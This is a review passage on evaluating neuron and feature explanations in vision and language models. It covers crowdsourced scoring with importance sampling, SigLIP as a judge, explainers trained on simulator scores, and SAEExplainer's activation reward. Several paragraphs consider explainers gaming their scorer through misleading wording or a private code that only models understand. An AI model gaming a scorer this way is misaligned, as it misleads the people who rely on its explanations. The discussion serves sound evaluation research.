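Most crowdsourced studies had asked people only how well a description fits the images that activate a neuron most. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to score descriptions across the whole range of activations. Their raters saw a description and 15 photographs, and selected those that showed the concept. The score is the correlation between these labels and the neuron's activations over 50,000 photographs. Having three people label every photograph would cost about $600 per description, so the researchers looked for a cheaper way to estimate the correlation.

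If the description is "lizards", a small random sample might not contain a single one. They therefore chose photographs with the help of SigLIP, the model that matches images with text. It gave a rough estimate of whether each one showed a lizard, and they sampled more heavily where this estimate and the neuron's activation were both far from average. The formula for the correlation corrects for the uneven sampling:

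$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the activation and $\bar{c}_i$ the label for photograph $i$, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The photograph's chance of being drawn is $q_i$ in this sample, compared with $p_i$ in an even sample. A photograph that is 20 times as likely to be drawn as in an even sample counts one twentieth as much. This sampling method reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels.

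The raters also got 13% of their labels wrong in a trial with five neurons that respond to clear concepts. This is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 500 of the 50,000 photographs show a lizard and each photograph gets one label, then at that error rate the raters will correctly select about 435 lizard photographs and wrongly select about 6,435 others.

Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine two people's labels with a prior, which is the probability of a lizard before anyone has looked. If both people see a lizard, the odds rise by a factor of $(0.87/0.13)^2$, or about 45:

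| Prior | Probability of a lizard after two people see one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 50% | 98% |

They tried two priors. The first was 1% for every photograph, so that only the human labels distinguished them. The second was SigLIP's estimate, limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%. The second prior reduced the number of labels needed by another factor of about five, but it also made a supposedly human score depend heavily on SigLIP. If SigLIP's estimate for a lizard is at the 0.1% minimum, two people who both see one can raise the probability only to 4%.

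With these savings, Oikarinen and colleagues scored 1,000 descriptions for $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. The descriptions came from five methods and covered 100 neurons in each of two models, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The table shows average correlations from SigLIP alone and from people with the 1% prior.

| Method | ResNet-50: SigLIP | ResNet-50: people | Transformer: SigLIP | Transformer: people |
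|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

The last two methods, which use language models to write descriptions, did no better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that these methods focus too much on the strongest activations and sometimes produce a poor description.

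For the transformer, the methods ranked in the same order with SigLIP's labels as with people's. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect ranked fourth with SigLIP's labels and second with people's, although the differences between it and the methods ranked near it are within the margin of error. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that SigLIP is a reliable judge. The evidence supports this for large differences between methods. But the winning method learned its descriptions from SigLIP's labels, so scoring with SigLIP could be expected to favour it. It also came first with people's labels, but by only 0.02 to 0.03, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02 on each score.

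As in detection, the raters judged whether an item fits a description and did not have to think about a neuron. The descriptions were also easy to apply, and the researchers warn that people without specialist knowledge may favour simple descriptions over more technical ones. The result shows that people and SigLIP recognise everyday concepts in similar photographs, but it doesn't extend to a description like "discourse markers that introduce an additional point".

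### Training an explainer on its score

A simulator that sometimes scores the wrong description higher does limited harm if researchers use it only for measurement, but more if they use its scores to choose or train explainers. Suppose a simulator's scores match people's on 95 out of 100 candidate descriptions, but it gives very high scores to the other five, which people can't use. The average score would hardly change, but anyone who picked the highest-scoring description would get one of those five. Agreement on ordinary descriptions therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on descriptions selected for their scores.

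*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Transluce, used a simulator's scores both to select descriptions and to train the model that writes them. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 sampled neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and was then trained on the ones the simulator scored highest. The trained version wrote 25 new descriptions for each of Llama's 458,752 neurons, with separate sets for positive and negative activations, and the simulator again picked the best. The process cost about five cents per neuron.

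On 100 random neurons, the model's descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The expert was one of the researchers, chosen from four people for consistently high scores. The expert could check descriptions with the simulator and revise them, and tried about three per neuron, while the model had 25 attempts. The comparison shows that a model with many attempts can write better descriptions for a simulator than a person with a few, but nobody measured which descriptions work better for human readers.

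Choi and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They also trained the simulator, using the explainer's descriptions and the neurons' real activations, so it could have learned connections that mean nothing to a person. For instance, if the explainer tended to write "specific technical terms" whenever a neuron responded to brackets, the simulator could learn to predict activity on brackets from that phrase. The description would then score highly even though it would mislead human readers.

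To check whether the trained simulator favoured the model's wording, they scored the same descriptions with a larger Llama model that had not received this training. The average scores fell to 0.38 for the model's descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The model's lead was about 11% with both simulators, so there is little sign of such a bias. But both simulators are Llama models and may share tendencies that people don't have.

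*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards an explanation for the activation it can produce. The explainer model receives a feature's direction, added to its own internal activity, rather than example texts. It first learns to describe the direction by imitating explanations from Neuronpedia. It then writes six explanations for each new feature, and another model writes four texts from each explanation. The explanation's reward is the feature's highest activation on any of the four texts. Two further rounds of training make the explainer more likely to write explanations with higher rewards.

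This reward doesn't depend on a simulator's predictions, so an explainer can't raise it with wording that only misleads a simulator about the activations. The explainer could still raise it with a private code if the model that writes the texts understood the code. Like other generation-based scores, the reward also doesn't penalise an explanation for leaving things out. SAEExplainer described one feature as responding to film titles with the word "Hates". Texts written from this description activated the feature strongly, while texts written from GPT-5's description, "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", did not activate it at all. GPT-5's explanation is clearly too broad, but SAEExplainer's could be too narrow and still get the same reward.

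He and colleagues found signs of such a trade-off. When the explainer chose from ten candidates instead of two, its explanations became more useful for generating texts that activate the feature but worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output.

### What a small test with people can show

Unlike Choi and colleagues, He and colleagues also tested their explanations on human readers. Three annotators each judged 50 features for every explainer. For each feature, they read an explanation and two texts, one that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it, and tried to pick the one that did. This is a true prediction test, and because the two texts were on similar subjects, a vague sense of the topic shouldn't be enough to choose correctly.

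| Explainer | Average correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 |
| Claude | 40.67 |
| GPT | 37.33 |
| Activation Oracles, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 31.67 |
| Neuronpedia's default explanations | 31.00 |

SAEExplainer learned from Neuronpedia's explanations and then from the activation reward, and its lead of almost 13 features over Neuronpedia is probably not due to chance. The training therefore produced explanations that at least these three annotators could use better than Neuronpedia's. This is the best available answer to the worry about private codes, because annotators given explanations in a private code would have scored close to 25, the score expected from guessing.

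The lead over Claude, however, could easily be due to chance, since it is only 131 correct judgements against 122, out of 150 each. A study would need roughly 570 independent judgements per explainer to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of six percentage points. Three people who judge the same features don't provide independent judgements, because one confusing feature can mislead all of them.

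The test also does not show how much the explanations helped, because annotators were never tested without them. The texts themselves might contain clues, for example if strongly activating texts tend to be odd or full of technical terms. If annotators could get 30 right without any explanation, Neuronpedia's explanations would have added almost nothing. Such clues would have helped with every explainer, so they affect the differences between explainers less than the scores themselves.

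The test also covers only part of understanding a feature. Annotators had to apply a description to a pair of texts, knowing that exactly one activated the feature. They did not have to estimate how strong the activation was, find the token that caused it, or notice that the feature is inactive on almost everything they might read. Someone who reads "film titles with the word 'Hates'" could pick the right text just by understanding those words, without knowing what the feature does in the model.

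To find out whether a simulator can replace people, researchers would have to test both on the same items, with and without the same explanations, and include some explanations that were selected for high scores. People wouldn't need to test every neuron. Choi and colleagues suggest collecting the activations that people predict from explanations and training a simulator to reproduce them. This simulator would have to copy people's mistakes too, and would give a low score to an explanation that only a model could use.
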